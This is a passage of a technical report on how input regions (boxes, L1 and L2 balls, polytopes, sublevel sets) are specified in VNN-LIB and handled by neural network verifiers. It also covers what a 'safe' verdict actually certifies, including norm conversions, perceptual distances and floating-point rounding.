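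Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, trained controllers to be easier to verify with the same condition. Their training divides the enclosing box into smaller boxes and splits those on which it can't yet prove the condition. The verifier starts from the resulting list, so its input region is a union of up to 29 million boxes, and the table gives the results for these runs. Shi and colleagues estimated the volume of each sublevel set by counting grid points, and the shares are calculated from their figures.

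| System | Inputs | Share of the box inside the sublevel set | Cases in the search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 88% | 12 | 1.8 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 8.4% | 17,940 | 2.7 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.0% | 154 million | 49 s |
| Quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 0.11% | 2.7 billion | 0.8 h |

On the last system, the certified region was 164 times as large as that of Yang and colleagues, and the verifier took about an eleventh of the time. The two studies used different controllers, so the comparison reflects differences in training as well as in the treatment of the region. The verifier did not finish within 12 hours when it started from the single enclosing box. For the six-input quadrotor, the list alone reduced the time from 144 to 49 seconds.

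A V so large that almost no state has V(x) < ρ would satisfy the condition trivially, so Shi and colleagues penalise a small sublevel set during training.

The same method handles shells, such as the region c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂ on which Li and colleagues check that V decreases for continuous-time systems. The inner limit excludes points near the target, where V and its rate of change approach 0 and are hard to separate from 0 with a bound. If the check succeeds, every trajectory that starts inside the outer limit reaches the small inner set in finite time, though the proof doesn't show that it reaches the target itself. The inner constraint only adds "or V(x) < c₁" to the output condition, and the verifier bounds V on each small box in the same way whether or not the region is convex.

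A second condition ensures that trajectories don't leave through the sides of the enclosing box. It applies only to the box's surface, which is a union of 2n flat boxes, each with one input fixed.

The lsnc benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) uses the same encoding. It puts the controller, a quadratic V and the quadrotor's equations in one network file, and its input regions are randomly chosen boxes. The method depends on splitting the inputs, however, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only systems with few inputs and that verification may fail when there are too many.

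## Which regions query languages and verifiers accept

To check a region, a user has to write it in a file the verifier can read, and the verifier has to store it in a form its algorithm can use. Either step can rule out a shape that the encodings in the earlier sections allow.

### One interval per input

Most verifiers read VNN-LIB, the field's common query format. A query consists of a network, stored in ONNX format, and a text file that constrains the network's inputs and outputs. The text file's syntax comes from SMT-LIB, the input language of general logic solvers such as Z3.

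Demarchi and colleagues, who proposed the format, say that the precondition bounds the input space. Their example is an adaptive cruise control network with three inputs. The car's own speed lies between 0 and 50, the relative speed of the car ahead between −50 and 50, and the distance between 0 and 150. In the file, each range becomes two inequalities on one variable, so the region is a box.

Loaders rely on such regular patterns. *TorchVNNLIB*, which converts VNN-LIB files into faster binary ones, first compares each file with five common structures that its developer says cover about 90% of real files. NNV's documentation page *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* describes a function that returns a vector of lower bounds, a vector of upper bounds and the constraints on the output. The documented workflow then builds the input set from the two vectors.

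NNV's star sets can represent any polytope, but two vectors can describe only a box. For the pentagon from the section on polytopes, the vectors would describe the whole square, which includes the counterexample (1, 1). To keep the fifth side, a user has to build the star set by hand and pass it directly to the analysis.

In principle, version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed input regions other than boxes. According to Roy and colleagues, it had the same logical connectives, comparisons and arithmetic operations as version 2.0. But it had no formal grammar, and solvers implemented incompatible variants of it, so whether a slanted constraint worked depended on the tool.

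### The three regions in VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. A file now has a line with the version number, then the network declarations, then the assertions. Without the version line, the running example on the box is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
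(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x₁, X[1] is x₂ and Y[0] is the margin. The last line describes the forbidden outputs. The point (1, 1) satisfies all the assertions, so a correct verifier returns it as a counterexample. (The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function of real numbers, which a later section discusses.)

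For the L1 ball, four assertions replace the two that define the box:

```
(assert (<= (+ X[0] X[1]) 1.0))
(assert (<= (- X[0] X[1]) 1.0))
(assert (<= (- X[1] X[0]) 1.0))
(assert (>= (+ X[0] X[1]) -1.0))
```

The L2 ball takes one:

```
(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 1.0))
```

Both of these queries are unsatisfiable, because the network is safe on the diamond and on the disc.

The grammar builds formulas from comparisons, "and" and "or". Numbers and variables combine through sums, differences and products. It has no quantifiers, division, absolute values or maximum. It also has no "not", but every comparison has an opposite that a user can write instead. A union of boxes uses "or", and the L2 shell with inner radius 0.6 adds a second assertion that the sum of squares is at least 0.36. A user can therefore write every region discussed so far in a file with two inputs.

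### Auxiliary variables

The L1 ball is hard to write in VNN-LIB for networks with many inputs. Its usual encoding adds a variable tᵢ for each input, but VNN-LIB requires every variable to belong to a declared network. Daggitt and colleagues explain that this restriction is deliberate, since most verifiers pass bounds through the network and other variables would be of little use to them. Without the extra variables, only the direct encoding remains, and it is infeasible for images.

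Version 2.0 opens a way around this, because one query may declare several networks. A user can declare a second, trivial network just for its inputs:

```
(declare-network aux
  (declare-input T real [2])
  (declare-output S real [1]))

(assert (and (<= X[0] T[0]) (<= (- X[0]) T[0])))
(assert (and (<= X[1] T[1]) (<= (- X[1]) T[1])))
(assert (<= (+ T[0] T[1]) 1.0))
```

The inputs T[0] and T[1] stand for t₁ and t₂, and the query never uses the second network's output S. The number of inequalities then grows only linearly with the number of inputs. The query follows the grammar, but it helps only if the verifier accepts queries with two networks.

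The alternative is to add a first layer to the network that computes the pixels from weights on the ball's corners, as in the section on L1 balls. But the user then no longer verifies the file that will be deployed. Roy and colleagues make the same objection to merging several networks into one file, which version 1.0 required of anyone who wanted to compare them.

Queries about two copies of a network also produce regions that aren't boxes. Suppose a user wants to know whether the running example's margin can change by more than 0.2 between two inputs of the square that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The region has four dimensions, two for each copy, and includes constraints such as X[0] − U[0] ≤ 0.1, where U is the input of the second copy. A loader that kept only intervals would drop these constraints, and the query would compare any two points of the square, however far apart.

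### What a verifier reports that it can solve

A verifier may not support every file that follows the grammar. The standard therefore defines "logics", which are named subsets of the language. SMT-LIB has long used such names, including QF_LRA for linear real arithmetic without quantifiers and QF_NRA for the nonlinear version. VNN-LIB 2.0 also specifies a command with which a verifier reports its capabilities. Roy and colleagues explain that this lets developers move to the new format without having to support multiple networks, hidden layers or nonlinear arithmetic straight away.

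The VNN-LIB Solver Database collects these reports. Its scripts install each registered verifier once, run the command, record the answer and delete the verifier. Users can then search for verifiers by the features they support, such as the arithmetic class POLY and convolutional layers, the example in the documentation. POLY presumably stands for polynomial constraints, which an L2 ball written as a sum of squares would need. The database ignores any criterion that a user leaves out, so a search for convolutional layers alone would also return tools that handle only linear regions.

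These records are self-reported. A tool can be correctly listed as accepting products of variables and still run out of time on every image-sized L2 ball, so the database is more useful for ruling tools out than for choosing among the rest.

Conversion tools let older verifiers handle part of the new language. VNN-LIB's Python package can rewrite arithmetic in linear form, turn a formula into a list of alternatives that contain no "or", and produce the format that earlier competitions used. The list can be very long when several inputs have gaps in their ranges, and an L2 ball cannot be converted exactly to linear constraints.

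### How four verifiers take their regions

Marabou 2.0 shows most directly how a region's shape affects the solver. Wu and colleagues describe a query as a set of constraints that the tool stores in four groups:

| Group | Example from the regions in this report |
|---|---|
| Bounds on single variables | the sides of a box |
| Other linear constraints | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, or the sides of the diamond |
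| Piecewise-linear constraints, which become linear after a case split | the network's ReLUs, or a choice between two boxes |
| Other nonlinear constraints | the squares in an L2 ball |

The distinction between bounds and other linear constraints matters because changing a bound takes little computation, whereas a new equation makes Marabou's simplex solver recompute its whole table. Marabou therefore prepares every case split in advance. For y = ReLU(z), it can add a variable a = y − z, with a ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The "on" case is then a ≤ 0 and the "off" case is y ≤ 0, so each case adds only a bound. Wu and colleagues report that avoiding new equations cut the simplex solver's running time by more than half.

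Marabou accepts VNN-LIB files, but its programming interface is more flexible. Users can add any linear constraint to a query or enter the whole query by hand, so they can include the auxiliary variables used to encode an L1 ball. One team used this interface for Decima, a job scheduler built on a graph neural network that is hard to represent in ONNX.

Marabou's complete search covers only linear and piecewise-linear constraints. Marabou can also refine its approximations of other constraints step by step, but the 2024 version did so only for the activation functions sigmoid and tanh, so it had no complete procedure for an L2 ball written with squares. Replacing the ball with a polygon or another linear enclosure from an earlier section avoids the problem but makes the region slightly larger.

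NNV's analysis accepts polytopes, but its VNN-LIB loader returns a box. MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, accepts unions of polyhedra and handles L1 and L2 distances through the objective.

α,β-CROWN starts from a box or a list of boxes in most of the work covered so far, though Chiu and colleagues also ran its bounding methods on L2 balls. A region that fits none of these forms can still reach the tool if extra layers in the network can compute the constraint, as with the sublevel sets of Lyapunov functions.

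### From one specification to many queries

Users tend to think in physical units or whole properties, and translating these into queries by hand is error-prone. Vehicle is a specification language whose compiler does the translation. A Vehicle specification may contain "for every" and "there is", and can transform variables before passing them to a network.

For a statement of the form "for every x in the region, the output is acceptable", Daggitt and colleagues describe these steps:

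1. The compiler negates the statement, which turns it into a search for an x in the region with a forbidden output.
2. It pushes every "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, so that "not (m > 0)" becomes m ≤ 0.
3. It introduces variables for the inputs and outputs of each use of a network.
4. It solves for the user's own variables in terms of the network's inputs and substitutes the result.
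5. It writes one or more VNN-LIB queries, and records that the original statement holds only if none of them has a solution.

Step 4 can change the shape of the region. In an example based on one that Daggitt and colleagues give, the user's variables are a₁ and a₂, and the network receives x₁ = a₁ + a₂ and x₂ = a₁ − a₂. The compiler solves these equations:

a₁ = ½(x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ½(x₁ − x₂).

If the user lets a₁ and a₂ each range from 0 to 1, the region is a box in the user's variables. In the network's inputs, it is an L1 ball of radius 1 around (1, 0), with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). A verifier that accepted only boxes would have to check the enclosing box [0, 2] × [−1, 1], which has twice the area. Ordinary normalisation avoids this problem because it scales each input separately, which maps boxes to boxes.

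Solving the equations element by element takes time proportional to n³, which Daggitt and colleagues consider impractical even for images of handwritten digits. Vehicle keeps each array as a single variable and breaks it into elements only where the specification does. On a set of representative specifications, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

Vehicle's compiler can't handle a claim that nests "for every" and "there is", such as "for every input in the region there is a nearby one with a different label". A VNN-LIB query can only test whether a solution exists. Vehicle allows nonlinear constraints on the user's variables, so a specification may contain an L2 ball, but Daggitt and colleagues note that few verifiers support such constraints.

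*Verifying a specification*, an older page of Vehicle's documentation, explains that one property may also need many queries because the formats that verifiers read often lack "or". The region for ACAS Xu's property 6 is a union of two boxes. The network scores five advisories, including "clear of conflict", and any of the other four could be chosen instead of it. Without "or", that makes 2 × 4 = 8 queries. Vehicle runs the verifier on each and works out the verdict for the property. A counterexample from any of the eight refutes the property, even if the verifier times out on the others. If seven are unsatisfiable and one times out, the property remains undecided.

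### Reading competition results

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the main public comparison of verifiers, and its benchmarks use some region shapes more than others. *VNN-COMP 2025 Report* (Kaulen, 2025) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit, and gives the example of a digit classifier with one image and a robustness threshold ε. The ACAS Xu benchmark, which has one or two boxes per property, has been included for years, and the 2024 benchmark for drone controllers also used boxes.

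Anyone may propose a benchmark for VNN-COMP, but the participating teams vote on which ones enter the regular and extended tracks. Each tool gets one vote, according to the competition's website. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark whose region shape few tools accept is unlikely to attract many votes.

The competition's rankings can therefore be of little use to someone whose region has another shape. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, but in the tests on L2 balls described earlier, branch-and-bound methods of the same kind proved fewer images safe than the affine-image method, which is designed for that shape. A user whose region is an L2 ball learns more from a comparison on L2 balls than from the competition's overall score.

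The change of format may widen the choice of input regions. Roy and colleagues wrote that the 2026 competition would use VNN-LIB 2.0 benchmarks, which have a standard way to express linear relations between inputs, multiple networks, and products of variables. Regions that use these features will appear only if proposers write them and the teams vote for them.

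## What a positive answer certifies

When a correct verifier returns "safe", the margin is positive at every point of the region the query describes. The verdict alone implies nothing about any other input. Users often want conclusions about a different region, such as a ball in another norm, or about a set that no formula captures, such as all images that look the same to a person. These conclusions need separate arguments.

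### Outer and inner approximations

A "safe" verdict on a region also holds for every subset of it, and if several regions are each verified safe, so is their union. If a user checks an approximation that contains the intended region, a "safe" verdict therefore covers the whole intended region. If the approximation is smaller and lies inside the intended region, the verdict covers only the part that was checked.

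| Region checked | Verdict "safe" | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the intended region (outer approximation) | holds for the intended region | may lie outside the intended region |
| Lies inside the intended region (inner approximation) | leaves the rest unchecked | is a counterexample for the intended region |

As with the box around the disc, a user must test any counterexample from an outer approximation against the intended constraints.

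In the running example, the box of half-width r is an outer approximation of the disc of radius r, and the box of half-width r/√2 is an inner one. The network is safe on boxes of half-width below 0.9, so the outer box proves the disc safe for every r below 0.9. The inner box gives a valid counterexample once r/√2 reaches 0.9, at r ≈ 1.273. Between these two radii, neither box query settles whether the disc is safe, and the disc's true threshold of 1.138 lies in this gap.

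A "safe" verdict on an inner approximation can be misleading, because the rest of the region may contain unsafe inputs. At radius 1.15, the smallest margin is 0.075 on the diamond but −0.018 on the disc around it. Users can also check an inner approximation without noticing, as happened when the program missed parts of the intended box for the take-off aircraft.

### Empty regions

An empty region contains no counterexample, so the correct verdict for it is "safe", whatever the network does. Roy and colleagues' semantics for VNN-LIB 2.0 give the same result, because contradictory assertions rule out every input.

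Small mistakes can empty a region. A user may swap the lower and upper limits of an input, or describe a pixel by the interval from 120 to 136 and then add the constraint that pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The contradiction is harder to see when every constraint is reasonable by itself, as in

0.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0.3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5.

Bounding methods give no warning when the input region is empty. Suppose the margin is −5 for every input, so the network is always wrong. The Lagrangian dual from the section on polytopes adds λ(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) to the margin and minimises over the box. On this box x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is at least 0.1, so the bound is −5 + 0.1λ. At λ = 51 the bound is 0.1, and the verifier reports "safe", which is correct because no point in the box satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5.

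To catch this, the user removes the assertion about the output and runs the query again. The remaining assertions only ask whether the region contains an input, so the expected answer is now "sat". For common shapes there are faster tests:

- For a box, every lower limit must be at most the upper limit.
- For a polytope, one linear program finds a point or shows that none exists.
- For an L2 ball cut by linear constraints, a convex quadratic program finds the nearest point to the centre that satisfies them. Its distance must not exceed the radius.

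Each piece of a union needs its own check, because one non-empty piece makes the whole query satisfiable. Testing a few inputs known to belong to the intended region, such as the original image or a recorded flight state, also helps catch a region that is non-empty but in the wrong place. Contradictory conditions on the output, such as m ≤ 0 together with m ≥ 1, have the same effect as an empty region. The user can check for these without the network by treating the outputs as free variables.

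### Converting a radius from one norm to another

The order of the norms from the first section determines which balls contain which others. For a network with n inputs, the table gives the largest radius in each norm that a "safe" verdict on a ball of radius ε certifies by inclusion.

| Verified ball | L-infinity radius | L2 radius | L1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε | ε | ε |
| L2 | ε/√n | ε | ε |
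| L1 | ε/n | ε/√n | ε |

A positive answer for an L2 radius of ε also certifies an L-infinity radius of ε/28 for a 784-pixel image and about ε/55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs.

These conversions rarely give a radius people would choose. For CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses the radii 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. At these radii, none of the three verdicts implies another. The L-infinity verdict certifies an L2 radius of only 0.031, about a sixteenth of the target. The L2 verdict certifies an L-infinity radius of about 2.3/255, and the L1 verdict certifies an L2 radius of 0.217.

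Inclusion also doesn't depend on the network, so the safe size it guarantees can be smaller than the true one. In the running example, the L2 threshold of 1.138 guarantees that boxes are safe up to half-width 0.805, but they are in fact safe up to 0.9.

### What two balls certify together

Verifying both an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball, neither of which contains the other, certifies more than verifying either one alone. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) calculated the largest Lp ball that fits inside the union of the two balls and the largest that fits inside their convex hull.

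For the union and the L2 norm, the calculation looks for the shortest vector outside both balls. Such a vector needs an entry of at least ε∞, and its absolute values must add up to at least ε₁. The shortest one has a single entry of ε∞ and spreads the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ evenly over the other n − 1 entries. Its length, which is the radius sought, is

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(n − 1)).

With the CIFAR-10 radii this is about 0.218, hardly more than the 0.217 from the L1 ball alone.

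The hull allows a much larger ball. Croce and Hein's proof analyses the hull's faces, but for L2 the dual-norm formula gives a shorter derivation:

1. In the direction of a vector a, the L1 ball reaches as far as a·x = ε₁‖a‖∞, and the L-infinity ball as far as ε∞‖a‖₁. The hull reaches the larger of the two.
2. The L2 ball of radius ρ reaches ρ‖a‖₂. It fits into the hull if, for every a, this is at most the hull's reach.
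3. Scale a so that the hull's reach is at most 1. Then no entry of a exceeds 1/ε₁ in absolute value, and the absolute values add up to at most 1/ε∞. The largest possible ρ is 1 divided by the length of the longest such vector.
4. The longest vector has as many entries of size 1/ε₁ as the sum allows, and one more entry for the remainder. Write ε₁/ε∞ = k + α, where k is a whole number and α is below 1. The squared length is then (k + α²)/ε₁².

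The radius is therefore

ρ = ε₁/√(k + α²),

which is close to √(ε₁ε∞) and does not depend on the number of inputs. For the CIFAR-10 radii, ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5 and ρ is about 0.614. (The 2021 paper prints 0.6178, but its own formula gives the smaller number.) Croce and Hein report that the L2 ball in the hull can be up to 3.8 times as large as the one in the union at 784 inputs, and up to 5.3 times at 3,072.

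#### When the verdicts extend to the hull

Two "safe" verdicts prove nothing about points of the hull outside both balls. Take an L-infinity ball of radius 0.85 and an L1 ball of radius 1.15 in two dimensions. The point (1, 0.425) lies halfway between the corner (1.15, 0) of the diamond and the corner (0.85, 0.85) of the square, but belongs to neither shape. The margin

|x₁ − 1| + |x₂ − 0.425| − 0.1,

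which four ReLUs can compute, is at least 0.05 on the square and at least 0.175 on the diamond. At (1, 0.425) it is −0.1.

This cannot happen if the margin is concave, because its minimum over the hull is then at a corner of one of the two balls, as with the two boxes in the section on unions. In the running example, the minimum is 0.1 on the square of half-width 0.85 and 0.075 on the diamond of radius 1.15, so their hull, an octagon, is safe. The octagon contains a disc of radius 1.084, close to the true threshold of 1.138, whereas the union of the two shapes contains only a disc of radius 0.901.

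A linear margin is concave, so the argument also applies to an ordinary ReLU network when both balls lie inside one of its linear pieces. Croce and Hein use this to bound robustness in every Lp norm. They compute the L1 and L-infinity distances from the input to the borders of its piece and to the extended decision boundaries. For each norm, the smaller of the two distances is the radius used in the formula.

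They also trained networks to increase these distances, then verified the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls separately with existing verifiers. On MNIST, with radii of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, the verifiers failed to prove 20.8% of images safe on all three balls. For every other training method in the comparison, most of which targeted a single norm, this share was at least 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, the share for their network was 64.6%, and the network misclassified 47% of the unmodified images.

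For deeper networks the hull is only a rule of thumb. In 2021 Croce and Hein adjusted an existing classifier with several pairs of radii whose product was constant. Across these pairs, the radius of the L2 ball inside the union varied from 0.13 to 0.44, while the radius of the one inside the hull stayed near 0.62. Attacks found similar L2 robustness in all the resulting networks, which matches the nearly constant radius in the hull. But this result comes from attacks on trained networks, so anyone who needs a guarantee for the L2 ball still has to verify it.

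### Small distances and visible changes

For ACAS Xu, the input region is the requirement itself, because the speeds and distances in the property are the conditions under which the advice has to hold. For images, a norm ball usually stands in for the set of changed images that still show the same thing, which nobody can write down. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike.

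Two images can look alike even when their pixel values are far apart. Sharif and colleagues point to earlier work in which a slight shift or rotation made a classifier label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. Both altered images look almost the same as the originals, but each is at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original, more than 30 times the usual radius of 0.5, and differs from it in at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values. A verdict on a ball of the usual size therefore doesn't cover small rotations.

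To test whether a small distance guarantees that two images look alike, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people for three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Separate groups labelled the original images, ordinary adversarial examples, and images altered to mislead people as well as the network. The studies compared labels rather than asking how similar two images looked, since images can be alike in many ways. If two groups label an image and its altered copy differently, the two cannot look alike. In the L0 study, which used handwritten digits, people had only a 3% chance of naming the digit correctly after about 4% of the pixels had changed. Sharif and colleagues note that published adversarial examples may still be imperceptible, but they find that the usual norms and thresholds also admit images that are perceptibly different.

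Other distances may do better, though the evidence is mixed. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested several distances against people's judgements of when a change becomes just noticeable. Pixel norms, a common index of image quality, and distances between a neural network's internal representations all failed to match these judgements. The L3 norm came closest, but with considerable variation. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the visibility of seven kinds of attack correlated well with LPIPS, a learned distance that compares the activations of an image classifier. Both results can be right, because a distance can correlate well with visibility across attacks without predicting the point at which a change becomes visible.

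A learned distance would also make the query harder. The region becomes a sublevel set of a second network, and extra layers can compute its constraint, as they did for Lyapunov functions. But LPIPS squares the differences between activations, so the query requires nonlinear arithmetic even if the classifier uses only ReLUs.

### Balls that reach another class

A region can also be too large. The usual robustness query requires the predicted class to stay the same throughout the ball, which is the wrong requirement if the ball contains images that really belong to another class.

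Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such images in MNIST. Their algorithm takes a digit and searches the data for the nearest image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then moves the digit towards that image as far as the radius permits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

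| L-infinity radius | Algorithm | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The team then ran a classifier whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the test images, it gives the correct class on the entire ball of radius 0.4. On the algorithm's 100 images it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images it agreed with people 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the proof is mathematically correct. The network satisfies the query, which requires the wrong label for these images.

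Choosing a smaller radius does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the nearest image of another class is at distance 3 from a given image, while a harmlessly shifted copy is at distance 10. A network verified at a radius below 3 may still misclassify the shifted copy, and one verified at a radius of 3 or more must misclassify the image of the other class. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if images of the same class are always nearer than images of another class. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a classifier with such a distance could copy the label of the nearest example.

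The data also limit the radius. If two images with different correct labels are less than 2ε apart, their balls of radius ε overlap, and no network can be correct on both balls. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, every ball around a valid image contains the uniform grey image, so at most one class can have verified examples.

Defenders of norm balls can reply that a precise partial guarantee is still worth having. Stronger attacks have since broken many defences that were supported only by tests, whereas a correct proof for a ball of radius 2/255 rules out all attacks within that ball, including ones nobody has invented yet. Radii of this size are also far below those at which the digits changed class.

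Tramèr and colleagues object that even cautious radii cause errors, because digit classifiers trained for L-infinity radii below 0.1 were already more likely than an undefended network to miss real changes of class. But training caused these errors, and verification doesn't change the network. The objection therefore applies to verified accuracy as a training target and doesn't reduce the value of an individual proof.

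### Regions made by a generator

Instead of choosing a distance, a user can learn the region from examples. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs that consist of a data point y and a perturbed version of it. The model learns to generate perturbed versions of y from a short list of numbers z, called the latent vector. The learned region works as follows:

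1. From y, the model computes a mean μ(y) and a scale σ(y) for each latent number.
2. A vector u ranges over the L2 ball ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε and determines the latent vector z = μ(y) + σ(y)·u, where the product is taken entry by entry.
3. The decoder, a further network, turns z and y into a perturbed data point.

An L2 ball suits this model because the model gives u a standard normal distribution, whose density depends only on the length of u. For the verifier, the decoder adds layers in front of the classifier, and the input region is an ordinary L2 ball in u. Chiu and colleagues cite such semantic changes as a practical reason to improve L2 verification. The latent space can also be small, which reduces the loss from enclosing the ball in a box. With 16 latent variables, the factor √n is only 4.

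The "safe" verdict covers only data points that the decoder can produce. In the running example, a generator that returned (−t, t) for t between −1 and 1 would give a smallest margin of 0.8. The "safe" verdict would be correct for these outputs, but they don't include the unsafe point (1, 1). To estimate what is missing, a user can take perturbed examples that were not used in training and search the latent ball for the closest output to each. If some have no close match, the region leaves out changes that occur in practice. The decoder may also produce unrealistic data points, and a counterexample among these may be of no interest.

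### Regions around sentences

A text classifier receives vectors, called embeddings, that another model computes from words or whole sentences. There are finitely many sentences of a given length, so their embeddings are isolated points, and a ball around one of them may contain no others. Such a ball passes the feasibility check because it contains its centre, but a positive answer then covers only one sentence.

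The region's shape affects how many texts it includes for its size. Suppose a sentence has its embedding at (0, 0) and a rewording has its embedding at (1, 0.1). An L-infinity ball around the first point needs radius 1 to include the second, so its area is 4. The smallest box that contains both points has area 0.1. With more rewordings, the user takes the smallest and largest value of each coordinate to get a box that includes them all. The set of all weighted averages of the embeddings is an even tighter region. The weights form a simplex, as in the corner description of the L1 ball, so k rewordings need only k weights.

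If the list of rewordings were complete, the user could run the network on each one and wouldn't need a verifier. The region is useful only for texts that aren't on the list. The user can test whether it covers them by setting some rewordings aside before building the region and counting how many fall inside.

### Real numbers, pixel values and rounding

The regions in the previous sections allow real-valued pixels, but stored images usually have 8-bit values, which allow only the 256 levels 0, 1/255, 2/255, ..., 1. The real-valued ball contains every stored image within its radius, so a "safe" verdict also holds for those images, but a counterexample may not be a possible stored image.

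Suppose each input in the running example can only be a multiple of 0.25. On the box of half-width 0.95, the verifier finds the counterexample (0.95, 0.95), with margin −0.1, but this point is not a possible input. The largest value either input can take in the box is 0.75, and the smallest margin over all possible inputs is 0.3. This is easy to correct for a box, because the user can move each limit inwards to the nearest allowed value. For 8-bit images, an L-infinity radius of 0.1 is 25.5 steps of 1/255, so checking a radius of 25/255 covers the same images.

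An L2 ball has no such correction, although the difference can be large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 8/255 limits the sum of the squared changes to 64 squared 8-bit levels. Each value that changes in an 8-bit image adds at least 1 to this sum, so an 8-bit image in the ball differs from the original in at most 64 of its 3,072 colour values. The real-valued ball also contains points that change every value slightly. An MILP can restrict each input to whole levels, but this takes one integer variable per input.

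The network's own arithmetic causes a more serious problem. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, while Roy and colleagues note that many verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers. The verifier then analyses a slightly different function from the one that runs, so the rules for outer approximations no longer protect the verdict. Take the network

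m = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸

with x between 1 and 2. Over the real numbers m equals x, so the network is safe. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. The sum x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸, and the computer returns m = 0, which is forbidden.

VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the choice explicit in the types of a query's variables. If the type is float32, for example, the variables range over 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the network has the meaning its file format defines. The type "real" lets the solver ignore rounding, and anyone who uses it accepts that the result may be unsound. Roy and colleagues included this type because they considered excluding the many solvers that need it just as undesirable as allowing unsound results.

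A real-valued verifier can still support a guarantee for the network as it runs, provided that a separate analysis bounds the rounding error. If the computed margin differs from the exact margin m by at most δ everywhere in the region, it is enough to prove m > δ instead of m > 0. Near a threshold, the margin may be too small to prove this stricter condition. On the ball with squared radius 1.295, the smallest margin in the running example is about 0.0007, so the proof would fail for any δ above that.
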